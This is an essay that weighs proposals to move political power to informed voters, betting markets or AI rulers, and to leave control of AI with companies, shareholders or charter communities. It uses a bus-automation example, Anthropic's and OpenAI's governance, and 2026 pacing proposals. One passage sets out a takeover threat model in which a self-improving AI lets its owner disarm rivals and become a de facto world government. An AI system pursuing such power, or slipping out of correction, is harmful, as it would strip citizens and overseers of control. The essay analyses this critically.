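Citizens' assemblies and AI delegates would give people more say. Some philosophers and economists think ordinary voters already have too much, because many know little about the questions they decide. To improve decisions, they propose shifting power to well-informed voters, people who bet on the results of policies, or AI systems.

To compare these proposals, imagine a city of 500,000 people with 1,000 bus drivers. A company offers to replace the whole fleet with driverless buses. This would save residents $10 million a year, or $20 each. It would cost the drivers $8 million, or $8,000 each on average, because many would find only lower-paid work.

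### Extra votes for the well-informed

In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan defends epistocracy, a system in which people who know more have more political power. Brennan's *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011) gives the main argument. A jury that convicted a man without considering the evidence, or because he was a Muslim, would wrong him even if he were guilty. Brennan concludes that people have a right to competent decisions whenever the stakes are high and the state will enforce the result. Elections meet both conditions, and each vote gives a citizen a little power over everyone else, so Brennan thinks voters, like jurors, should have to be competent.

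In the Los Angeles Times (2016), Brennan wrote that epistocracy should spread power widely and keep courts, a bill of rights and limits on government. One version gives everyone a vote, and extra votes to those who pass a test of basic political knowledge. Suppose 40% of the city's voters pass and receive three votes each. If 60% of them and 40% of the other voters favour driverless buses, the plan loses with 48% support under equal voting but wins with 53% when the extra votes are counted.

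In another version, a lottery picks 10,000 citizens, who may vote only after completing a course. They could spend the course studying the buses' safety record. This version is close to a citizens' assembly with binding powers.

Knowledge tests would favour people who are already well off. Brennan's *The Demographic Objection to Democracy* (2020) accepts that white, rich, male and employed Americans score higher on average than black, poor, female and unemployed ones. If displaced drivers resembled today's unemployed, they would lose political influence just after losing their jobs. Brennan replies that democracy has the same fault, since advantaged people vote more.

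Brennan's preferred remedy is "enlightened preference voting". Everyone votes, and statisticians estimate what the public would want if it were fully informed, while correcting for differences between demographic groups. The government publishes the raw data so others can check the calculation. Brennan ranks eight systems from least to most favourable to advantaged voters, with enlightened preference voting first and the lottery second. Ordinary democracy comes third or fourth, depending on whether voting is compulsory. Extra votes come seventh, and restricting the vote to competent people, which Brennan defended in 2011, comes last.

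The correction may not be enough. Ingham and Wiens argue in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy* that choosing voters for their observed competence will often bias the electorate. In the bus case, people who passed might be more likely to own cars, and statisticians could correct for this only if they had measured car ownership. The official result could also be yes even though most people had voted no, and the losing voters would have to trust a statistical model that few of them could follow.

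### Voting on goals and betting on policies

In *Futarchy*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes that voters set goals while betting markets determine which policies to adopt. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, which could include health, leisure and inequality as well as income. A policy would become law if betting prices clearly indicated that it would raise this measure.

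For the buses, the city might use a welfare index from 0 to 100 and open two markets. In the first, each contract pays $1 for every point on the index five years from now, but only if the city automates the buses. If it doesn't, the organisers cancel all trades and return the money. Contracts in the second market pay the same amount, but only if the city doesn't automate the buses, and trades are cancelled if it does. If contracts trade at $62 in the first market and $60 in the second, traders expect the city to score two points higher with driverless buses, and the city buys them.

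Hanson prefers markets to officially appointed experts, who might serve their own interests. Traders lose money when they are wrong, which gives ignorant people a reason to stay out and informed people a reason to join in. Hanson also argues that markets have a good record. Racetrack odds improve on the forecasts of racing experts, orange juice futures have improved on official weather forecasts, and an internal market at Hewlett-Packard beat the company's own forecasts of printer sales. All those bets were settled quickly, whereas traders in the bus market would have to wait five years. Hanson (2013), in *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?*, works through 33 design issues. No government has tried the system.

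One difficulty is that the markets measure what goes along with a policy, which may differ from what the policy causes. Suppose the index will be 70 in a healthy economy and 50 in a recession, that both are equally likely, and that driverless buses would lower it by 2 points either way. If officials would buy the buses in 80% of healthy economies but only 20% of recessions, the expected index is

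with the buses: 0.8 × 68 + 0.2 × 48 = 64
without them: 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 50 = 54.

Traders would correctly price the buses 10 points higher, even though buying them does harm. The error shrinks if the decision is made at a fixed time and based only on prices, as Hanson intends. It returns if officials who know more than the traders can influence which policies are adopted.

The bus company might also buy contracts to push up the first price. Other traders could profit by betting against it, but only if they had enough money and were confident that the price was wrong.

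A harder problem is that much of the dispute is about the index itself. If the index counts every dollar equally, the buses bring a net gain of $2 million a year. If it counts each dollar lost by a driver twice, they bring a net loss of $6 million. The weights voters chose, perhaps years earlier and without thinking about bus drivers, would therefore determine whether the buses were approved. Futarchy leaves voters more control than it may seem to, since they could vote to change the weights, but the drivers would have to persuade them to change a formula that covers the whole economy.

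### Government by AI

Programmers have already put chatbots forward as politicians. Lechterman mentions Alisa, a candidate against Vladimir Putin in Russia's 2018 presidential election, and SAM, developed in New Zealand for a similar purpose. Both were simple programs that answered voters' questions. A council of such systems would debate the buses and vote, and citizens could still replace them at the next election.

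Jamie Susskind's "data democracy" would rely less on elections. A central system would use data such as people's journeys and purchases to infer what they want. The data would show who takes the night bus, but the system could wrongly treat habits as values. For example, someone who always drives may still want the city to keep its bus drivers.

Lechterman also describes an "algocrat", an AI ruler that follows its own judgement of justice and the common good. It would have access to everything published and to data on what citizens want, and would decide which of their wishes should count. It would need no campaign donations and have no wealthy friends. In the best case, an algocrat would see that the gains from driverless buses could more than cover the drivers' losses. It might replace drivers only as they retired, compensate the rest in full and keep attendants on routes where passengers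 felt unsafe.

Lechterman argues that rule by AI seriously challenges the usual defences of democracy. Anyone who values democracy only for its results would have to accept an AI ruler that reliably achieved better ones. Others value democracy because it treats citizens as equals, but an AI ruler need not place any citizen above another. The remaining defence is self-determination, the idea that people should be able to see their society as something they made. Lechterman accepts that many people might give this up for a large reduction in injustice.

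### What makes the expert the boss

In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), the political scientist Robert Dahl answered Plato's older proposal that specially trained guardians should rule because they would know what was good for everyone. Dahl replied that governing takes moral judgement as well as technical knowledge. Engineers may know how often a driverless bus brakes too late, but engineering cannot settle how much risk to passengers is worth $20 a year to each resident. Guardians would also have to want the public good, and keep wanting it once in power.

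Dahl accepted that people sensibly rely on experts all the time. A patient lets a surgeon decide how to operate, but can refuse the operation or find another surgeon. Under guardianship, where experts rule, citizens would lose the final say, and with it any safe way to correct a mistake. Dahl also thought that people excluded from power could not count on others to protect their interests.

A single AI system could have far more technical knowledge than any human guardian, and might also show sound moral judgement. But citizens would need a way to know whether it was still ruling well. If they could inspect and dismiss it, they would still be in charge, and the AI would be an adviser or an official. Otherwise, they would depend on the system or on whoever could alter it.

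David Estlund's objection in *Democratic Authority* (2008) applies even to a ruler who is always right. Estlund points out that knowing better than other people does not by itself entitle anyone to command them. He calls the belief that it does the expert/boss fallacy. A doctor may be right about a neighbour's diet but can't order the neighbour to follow it. Estlund argues that political power needs a justification that all reasonable points of view could accept, and that reasonable people will disagree about who the experts are.

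Brennan answers, in a passage quoted by Econlib (2011), that epistocracy doesn't depend on this fallacy. The competence principle only stops incompetent people from ruling others, and doesn't give anyone a right to rule for being clever. Brennan concedes that restricted suffrage doesn't meet Estlund's requirement, but thinks subjecting people to incompetent voters is a worse injustice.

That reply is reasonable, but removing some people's votes gives everyone else more power over them. The comparison with juries also fits the bus drivers badly. Courts keep defendants off their own juries but give them a lawyer, a hearing and a right to appeal. A driver who failed the test would have none of those protections and would have to accept a decision made largely by other people.

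### Many minds and shared errors

Perhaps ordinary voters don't need protection from their own ignorance. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed that a crowd can be much wiser than its members. Suppose 1,001 people vote on a question that has a right answer, each is right with probability 0.51, and their errors are independent. The chance that the majority is right is

Σ (1001 choose k) × 0.51ᵏ × 0.49¹⁰⁰¹⁻ᵏ, for k from 501 to 1001.

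If 1,001 voters each independently have a 51% chance of being right, about 510.5 of them are right on average, with a standard deviation of 15.8. A majority needs only 501 voters, so the majority is right about 74% of the time. With 10,001 voters, it is right about 98% of the time.

The theorem alone doesn't favour democracy. A panel of 101 experts who are each right 60% of the time would also be right 98% of the time by majority vote. If each voter is right 49% of the time, a majority of 1,001 voters is right 26% of the time, and a larger electorate does worse. Brennan thinks voters often make systematic mistakes, which would make them right less than half the time on some questions.

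Shared errors can cancel the benefit of having many voters. Suppose 101 of the 1,001 voters copy a newspaper that is right 51% of the time, while the other 900 still decide independently. The 101 vote as a bloc that is nearly always large enough to decide the result, so the majority is right only about 51% of the time, hardly better than a single voter. If the 101 instead copy an AI system that is right 90% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time. A good common source helps a great deal, but it gives whoever controls it power over the result. Because copies of one AI ruler would share the same errors, a thousand of them would judge little better than one.

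Lechterman's algocrat might reason better than any citizen, but Hélène Landemore argues in *Democratic Reason* (2013) that differences among a group's members can matter more than their individual ability. People with different experience notice different problems. Drivers know which stops are dangerous in winter, wheelchair users know how often the ramp sticks, and engineers know when the sensors fail. Landemore draws on a model by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which a varied group of problem-solvers can outperform a group of the best individuals, who tend to get stuck at the same point. The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that this result follows almost directly from the model's assumptions and has little bearing on real groups.

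Another result of Page's is simpler. For any set of numerical guesses,

squared error of the average guess = average squared error − average squared distance from the average guess.

Suppose three people guess that the buses will save $6 million, $10 million and $17 million a year, and the true figure is $10 million. Their average guess is $11 million, which has a squared error of 1. The individual guesses have an average squared error of about 21.7, and averaging the guesses removes about 20.7 of that because they differ. One person was exactly right, but the city couldn't have known beforehand whom to trust. If the other two had copied the $17 million guess, averaging wouldn't have reduced the error.

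Landemore's argument is strongest for questions of fact and for problems whose solutions everyone can recognise. It is weaker where people's interests conflict. There may be a right answer about how many accidents driverless buses will cause, but Condorcet's theorem does not apply if "right" means something different to drivers and passengers.

### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI minister called Diella and promised that public tenders would be "100% incorruptible". Diella had started that January as a chatbot on the government's website. According to the Albanian Government, by September it had handled 972,000 interactions, and 36,000 documents carried its digital seal.

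Diella, Albania's "AI minister", was not legally a minister. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reported that Albania's constitution requires ministers to be natural persons. The decree appointing the cabinet did not list Diella, and made Prime Minister Edi Rama responsible for setting up and running it. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reported that Diella was still a chatbot in February 2026. An actor was suing the government for €1 million over the use of her face and voice, which she said she had licensed only for a government website's assistant. The government rejected the claim.

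In August, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported that prosecutors were investigating the agency that built Diella. The prosecutors accused senior officials there of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. Nobody had been indicted, and Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders. The government had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders. A month later, Rama told the United Nations that Albania had created Diella to make services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026).

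Albania's example therefore provides hardly any evidence about how well an AI would govern. It does show that an "AI minister" can leave power with the person who appointed it while making it less clear who is to blame.

### How well automated systems decide

In 2022 Raphael Koster and colleagues at DeepMind tested AI on a small distributive question. People played an online investment game in which some started with more money than others, and an AI system designed a rule for sharing the returns. The rule partly made up for the initial inequality and penalised players who contributed little. Most players preferred it to rules designed by humans. Koster's team called the approach "Democratic AI". Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh object to that name in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, arguing that politics also needs leadership, organised groups and debate, during which people may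 change their minds. The AI also had a much easier task than a city council, because everyone in the game agreed on what was at stake and the system could use the players' votes to judge whether it had succeeded.

Language models have been less consistent on moral dilemmas. Vanessa Cheung and colleagues reported in 2025 that most of the models they tested tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse the decision. Such a model might advise against replacing the bus drivers and also against keeping them. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may be more consistent.

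Australia's "Robodebt" scheme shows the danger of automating decisions on a large scale, although it used a simple formula rather than AI. From 2015 to 2019 the government estimated welfare recipients' fortnightly earnings by averaging their annual income, which gave wrong figures for anyone with irregular work. It then demanded repayment of about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people, who had to prove that they did not owe the money. Legal challenges ended the practice, and in 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". The same error affected hundreds of thousands of people because one formula had replaced many checks by officials.

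### What people tell pollsters

Many people like the idea of AI in government. According to the World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019), a quarter of 2,500 adults surveyed in seven European countries that year preferred AI to politicians for making policy decisions. More than half of the same people worried about robots taking jobs. A 2021 survey cited by Lechterman found that 51% of Europeans would replace at least some politicians with AI, as would more than 75% of Chinese respondents, 40% of Americans and 31% of Britons. Replacing some politicians is a milder proposal, so the higher figure doesn't necessarily mean that support in Europe doubled.

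In a Rasmussen Reports poll of likely American voters aged 18 to 39, 41% would let an advanced AI system control most policy decisions and 49% were opposed (*41% of young voters would give artificial intelligence government power*). Opponents were more likely than supporters to feel strongly. In the same poll, 36% would let AI determine people's individual rights (Sharyl Attkisson, *(POLL) 41% of young voters say they’d give AI government power*, 2025). Rasmussen partnered on the poll with the Heartland Institute, which campaigns against government regulation. A Quinnipiac University poll of American adults of all ages in March 2026 found low trust in AI.

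These answers probably reflect dislike of politicians as much as confidence in AI. Someone who would happily replace a bad council with AI may not have considered how to remove the AI if it governed badly.

### Better served but without power

| Proposal | Influence | Refusal | Reach | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistocracy | More for people who pass the test, less for others | Adds nothing | Depends on the same legislatures and inspectors as now | Whoever writes the test can shrink the electorate |
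| Futarchy | Over goals, but only indirectly over policies | Adds nothing | Could settle a policy before deployment, if officials must obey the result | Depends on officials honouring the result |
| Rule by AI | As much as the system allows | None, unless someone builds it in | Potentially very good, since AI could review every deployment in advance | Depends on the system and on anyone who can change it |

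Rule by AI could do better than elections on reach, because an AI government could act as quickly as companies deploy new systems. The best argument for it on durability is that it might protect people whose labour nobody needed, if its values included their welfare and no owner or official could alter it. But nobody could correct such a system either, so citizens would have to be sure of its values before they handed over power.

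A good AI ruler might pay a bus driver full compensation where an elected council, under pressure to cut taxes, would offer a month's wages. The driver would have more money and security under the AI. But like Pettit's slave with a kind master, the driver would have no power to keep them if the AI changed its policy the next year.

Brennan would answer that the driver never had such power. He wrote on Marshal Zeringue's book blog (2016) that the right to vote protects a person from domination no better than a lottery ticket protects against poverty. That is fair for one vote in a large electorate, but 1,000 drivers, with their families and the passengers who support them, could decide a close council election. They would lose that power under an AI ruler because there would be no elections.

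A city could get many of the benefits without giving up that power. AI could draft the plan, and betting markets could forecast accidents and savings. An elected council would make the decision, and the drivers would have a right to delay it until someone independent had heard them. The council would sometimes reject a better plan than its own, but voters could then replace the council.

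## Judging proposals to leave control with companies, owners or self-chosen communities

An elected council can reject driverless buses, but it has no say in how a developer trains the AI that drives them. Companies make those decisions now, and some people think they should keep making them, with better internal checks. Others would rely on shareholders, or let people move to communities whose rules they like.

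### Why companies might do better than governments

Companies can act faster than governments. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) compares AI development to a military campaign, in which commanders in the field face decisions that no rulebook covers.

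Companies also know their own systems better than officials do, and customers who dislike one chatbot can switch to another. A company cannot tax, conscript or imprison people as a government can, and it can sometimes restrain a government. Anthropic did this when it refused to drop its contract terms against domestic surveillance.

These are good reasons to leave most technical decisions to companies. But competition mainly protects people who buy AI, and when a bank installs a voice bot, the buyer is the bank, not its clerks. Competition also discourages caution. Bostrom points out that if one company gives up a harmful but profitable product, another may sell it.

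### Who can overrule Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. It also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust with places for five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company. A special class of stock lets the trustees elect some of the directors. The number of directors they could elect was to grow in stages, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

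Anthropic announced that directors appointed by its trust became a majority of the board when Vas Narasimhan joined. One of those directors later left. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reported in early October that the trust's appointees held only three of the six filled seats and that the chief executive could break a tie.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. It also says that the seven founders, through a company, hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the choice of the remaining directors. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that this share lapses once that company has had fewer than three founders as members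 for 90 days.

The listing also changed who could overrule the trust. According to Fortune (2026), a large enough majority of investors could end the trust before the listing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can now overrule the trust. If so, power over the trustees has shifted from outside investors towards the people the trustees are supposed to supervise.

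The trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former head of America's central bank, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. They may use their power wisely, but they choose their own successors, and the public cannot appoint or remove them.

OpenAI began as a charity and later set up a for-profit company. In October 2025 it turned that company into a public benefit corporation, after the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained 20 concessions. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them, according to Delaware News (2025). Under the agreement published by the California Attorney General (2025), the foundation keeps these powers for as long as it holds its special shares.

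In safety decisions, the company's directors must put OpenAI's mission before profit. The foundation can also halt the release of a model, according to *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed the original plan. But Neowin reported that when the new structure began, every director of the foundation also sat on the company's board. If the company approved a release, the foundation could stop it only if many of the same people reversed their decision.

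Delaware and California elect their attorneys general, so voters in two states have some indirect power over OpenAI. The company must tell Delaware's attorney general before it makes any major change to its governance, according to Mondaq. These commitments may not last. One person Fortune interviewed would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to change the agreement to make a stock-market listing easier.

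Even a clear legal power can fail in practice. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, investors applied pressure, and Altman was back four days later. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board (Stokel-Walker 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

The board had the legal authority, but the staff had leverage because OpenAI could not replace hundreds of researchers at once. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies, so researchers may have less leverage in the next dispute. A board could then remove a popular chief executive more easily, but employees would also have less power to resist a reckless one.

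### Selling shares to the world

Bostrom would rely on shareholders more than on trustees. Under his "Open Global Investment" proposal, one or more companies would develop transformative AI and sell shares to people and governments around the world. The companies would still have to follow safety rules set by their home government. Bostrom calls this "basically the status quo" and does not claim to be strongly convinced by it.

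Leaving control with owners is attractive mainly because property law already exists and has been tested for centuries, whereas governments might need years to set up a new international body. Foreign powers that owned part of an American company might also feel less need to race or sabotage it.

Bostrom argues that this would be fairer to the world than an American government project, using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality. It is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 if one person owns everything. If a share s of the world's people own a project equally and everyone else owns nothing, the coefficient is

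1 − s.

Americans are 4.2% of the world's population, so a project owned equally by all of them would score about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that worldwide share ownership scores between 0.90 and 0.92, which is slightly less unequal.

Among Americans, however, a public project would spread ownership more equally. It would give them equal stakes, at least on paper, while the richest 1% of Americans own 54% of the shares that Americans hold in listed companies. The coefficient also measures how shares are distributed, not votes. In Bostrom's example, some shares carry one vote, some ten and some 1,000. If founders held 1% of all shares, each with 1,000 votes, and everyone else held one-vote shares, the founders would cast 91% of the votes. Bostrom would prefer both profits and votes to be spread widely, but founders have little reason to agree to that.

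Anyone with money and access to a stockbroker, including citizens and governments of rival countries, could buy the one-vote shares, perhaps up to a limit of 20% for each country. Shares with more votes might be reserved for founders and citizens of countries that had accepted a framework for responsible AI. People without savings could not buy any shares. Bostrom suggests that charities, religious organisations or public wealth funds could hold shares for them, but the poor would then depend on how those bodies voted.

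When Bostrom wrote the proposal in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic were privately owned, and small investors could buy into them only indirectly. Anthropic's later listing let small investors buy shares directly but gave them hardly any control. According to its filing, public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. Lichtenberg's figures imply that the company has roughly 17 billion shares, or about 50 for each American. At the issue price of $83, reported by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, 50 shares would cost about $4,100. Even if every American bought 50 shares, seven founders could still outvote them all on most matters.

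Bostrom's plan would also limit what voters could do through their government. The United States would promise not to nationalise the company, impose special taxes on it or force foreign owners to sell. Data centres might need regular signals from several other countries to keep running, so that those countries could shut them down if the American government broke these promises.

Such promises would make it harder for a dictator to seize the company. They would also rule out Bernie Sanders's plan to take half of AI companies' stock for the public. Bostrom wants political and economic elites to own shares so that they will resist such measures. Voters could still have the company regulated, but displaced workers who wanted a share of its profits would face opposition from many of the most powerful people in the world.

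### Leaving instead of voting

People who dislike how an organisation treats them can complain or leave. The economist Albert Hirschman called these "voice" and "exit" in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). A credible threat to leave can make leaders listen to complaints, but leaving can also remove the people who would complain. Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though lorries competed with them. The customers who would have complained loudest had switched to lorries, and the railways could survive on public money without them.

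Some reformers want to make it easier for people to leave a whole system of government. In 2009 the economist Paul Romer proposed charter cities, new cities built on empty land under different rules from the surrounding country. Romer hoped that a foreign government with a good reputation would guarantee the rules. In *The Network State* (2022), the investor Balaji Srinivasan suggested starting with an online community, which would buy land in several countries and eventually seek diplomatic recognition.

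Communities like these could try different rules for AI. One might require human teachers, and another might let employers automate whatever they liked. Newcomers would have agreed to the rules by moving there, and other places could copy what worked.

But a new community needs a state to tolerate it. In 2013 Honduras passed a law allowing zones with their own regulations, and an American-backed company set up one called Próspera on the island of Roatán. The Honduran congress voted to repeal the law in 2022, and the supreme court ruled the zones unconstitutional in 2024. By then, Próspera's developer had claimed nearly $11 billion in compensation from Honduras. If voters later reject a company's charter, they may therefore have to pay the company a very large sum.

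A right to leave also does little for someone nobody wants to admit. Suppose a private city spends $8,000 a year on services for each resident. It gains $7,000 by admitting an engineer who pays $15,000 in fees, but loses $5,000 on a displaced clerk who can pay only $3,000. Today the city might want the clerk anyway, because its shops and offices need staff. If AI did that work, cities would compete for people with capital and have no commercial reason to compete for anyone else.

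A basic income of $10,000 a year that people could take with them would make the clerk more welcome, because the clerk could then pay the full cost of the services. But the money would come from the country the clerk had left, and its legislature could stop paying people who moved away. The clerk would no longer live there to protest, and might no longer be able to vote there.

### Whether governments should lead the first project

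*AGI and World Government* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, argues nearly the opposite of Bostrom. It claims that whoever first builds AI that matches human abilities in every area will decide whose instructions it follows. If that AI then improves itself very quickly, its owner might be able to automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other countries and stop anyone else from catching up. The AI project would then have become a world government without anyone having planned it.

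Nobody has designed or tested company governance for political power. A chief executive might outwit the board, collude with it or ignore it once the company's AI was powerful enough. Even if the board kept control, the largest shareholders would in effect govern everyone else.

Forethought therefore favours a project led by several democratic governments under a temporary agreement. Each country would have a fixed share of the votes, so that no country could gain votes by creating large numbers of digital citizens. Forethought holds these views weakly. It argues only that the danger of an accidental world government makes such a project more attractive, and leaves open whether it would be best overall. It also thinks a private company is the least likely to become a world government, because the company's own government could take it over first. But that takeover would be hasty and would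 probably exclude other countries.

The point about company governance holds even if AI never improves itself that fast. A board that answers to investors has no duty to listen to a call-centre worker, and people who own no shares cannot vote against the board.

The main objection to a government project is that it would give the most powerful AI to an institution that already has police and an army. Bostrom cites the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew about it, and Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt died. Bostrom prefers to divide power so that a company and a government can each block the other.

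Forethought's coalition would instead divide power among governments, so the other members could object if one became authoritarian. But governments can keep secrets together, and none would have much reason to defend another country's displaced workers. Democratic control would require legislatures and courts that could see what the project was doing and stop it.

### What company insiders ask for

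Many people inside AI companies now want governments to do more. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They wanted the ability to slow down later and did not call for an immediate slowdown, as Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

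They turned to government because a company that slows down alone may lose its lead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each does better by not cooperating. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as confirming the problem. The company plans to use AI to improve its own AI, and warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails.

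*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law that would require the most advanced developers to carry out risk assessments, undergo outside testing and have independent evaluators working inside their companies. Governments could block risky training, and developers would have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a pause, arguing that authoritarian states must not build the most powerful AI first.

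Amodei suggests a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days. The company may lengthen this later, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days hopelessly inadequate and supposes that six more generations of models might be enough to reach a dangerous level. Over six generations, 14-day waits would add up to 12 weeks, and the proposed legal waits to 12 to 18 months. The real delay would be shorter in both cases because developers could keep using their older models for research.

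Others suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the phrase about the November plan, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). In October Sacks had attacked a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and Sacks warned that it would eventually apply to most start-ups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

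That warning is reasonable because computing gets cheaper. If its cost fell by 30% a year, a training run that costs $10 million today would cost $1 million in six and a half years. Legislators can fix this by raising the threshold over time or by exempting companies with low revenue, as California's SB 53 does for its main duties.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself, because Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, likewise wants regulation but would not leave its design to Anthropic and OpenAI.

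Amodei answers that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, and that it has begun to follow the proposed rules before any law requires it to. The rules would also bind Anthropic. A wait that applied only to models ahead of all others would hurt the leading company most, since its competitors could use the time to catch up. Audits and paperwork would burden small companies more, because they find them harder to afford. Legislators can therefore judge each rule by whom it would burden, without deciding whether Amodei is sincere.

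A larger problem for workers is that the letter and the plan, like SB 53, deal with developers, so they would give a bank clerk no say over how the bank uses a voice bot. Slower development might still help workers indirectly by giving legislatures more time to pass laws on how employers use AI.

### How the arrangements do on the four tests

| Arrangement | Influence | Refusal | Reach | Durability |
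|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company trustees | Almost none for citizens, apart from two states' attorneys general at OpenAI | OpenAI's foundation can halt a model, but workers cannot | Can act before a model's release, but does not bind employers | Does not depend on labour, but insiders may be able to overrule trustees |
| Open Global Investment | In proportion to the votes people own | None for small shareholders | Regulation continues, but governments give up some powers | Property rights may last, but mainly protect people with property |
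| Charter cities and network states | Some for residents whom the community wants to keep | People can leave if they can afford to and have somewhere to go | Only inside the community | Depends on the host state and on residents' money |
| Government-led project | Through elections, if voters know what the project is doing | None for workers unless a law adds it | Good for the project's own AI | Poor if the AI replaces soldiers and officials |
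| Amodei's proposed law | Through elected legislators | Governments could block training, but workers could not block a use | Good for developers, none for employers | Depends on legislators keeping the law |

Anthropic's trust shows that one share can carry a great deal of power without any right to profits. Governments have used such shares, usually called golden shares, to keep a veto over companies they don't own. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel in 2025, the American government received a golden share that lets it block certain plant closures and transfers of jobs abroad. That September, US Steel told workers in Granite City, Illinois, that it would stop processing steel there, but reversed the decision after the administration objected.

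A golden share in a large employer could give the public a similar veto over replacing the company's staff with AI, for far less money than buying the company. In the US Steel case, however, the president held the veto, so the workers were lucky that he wanted to use it. A legislature could instead give the share to an independent body that had to hear from the affected workers and publish the reasons for its decisions.
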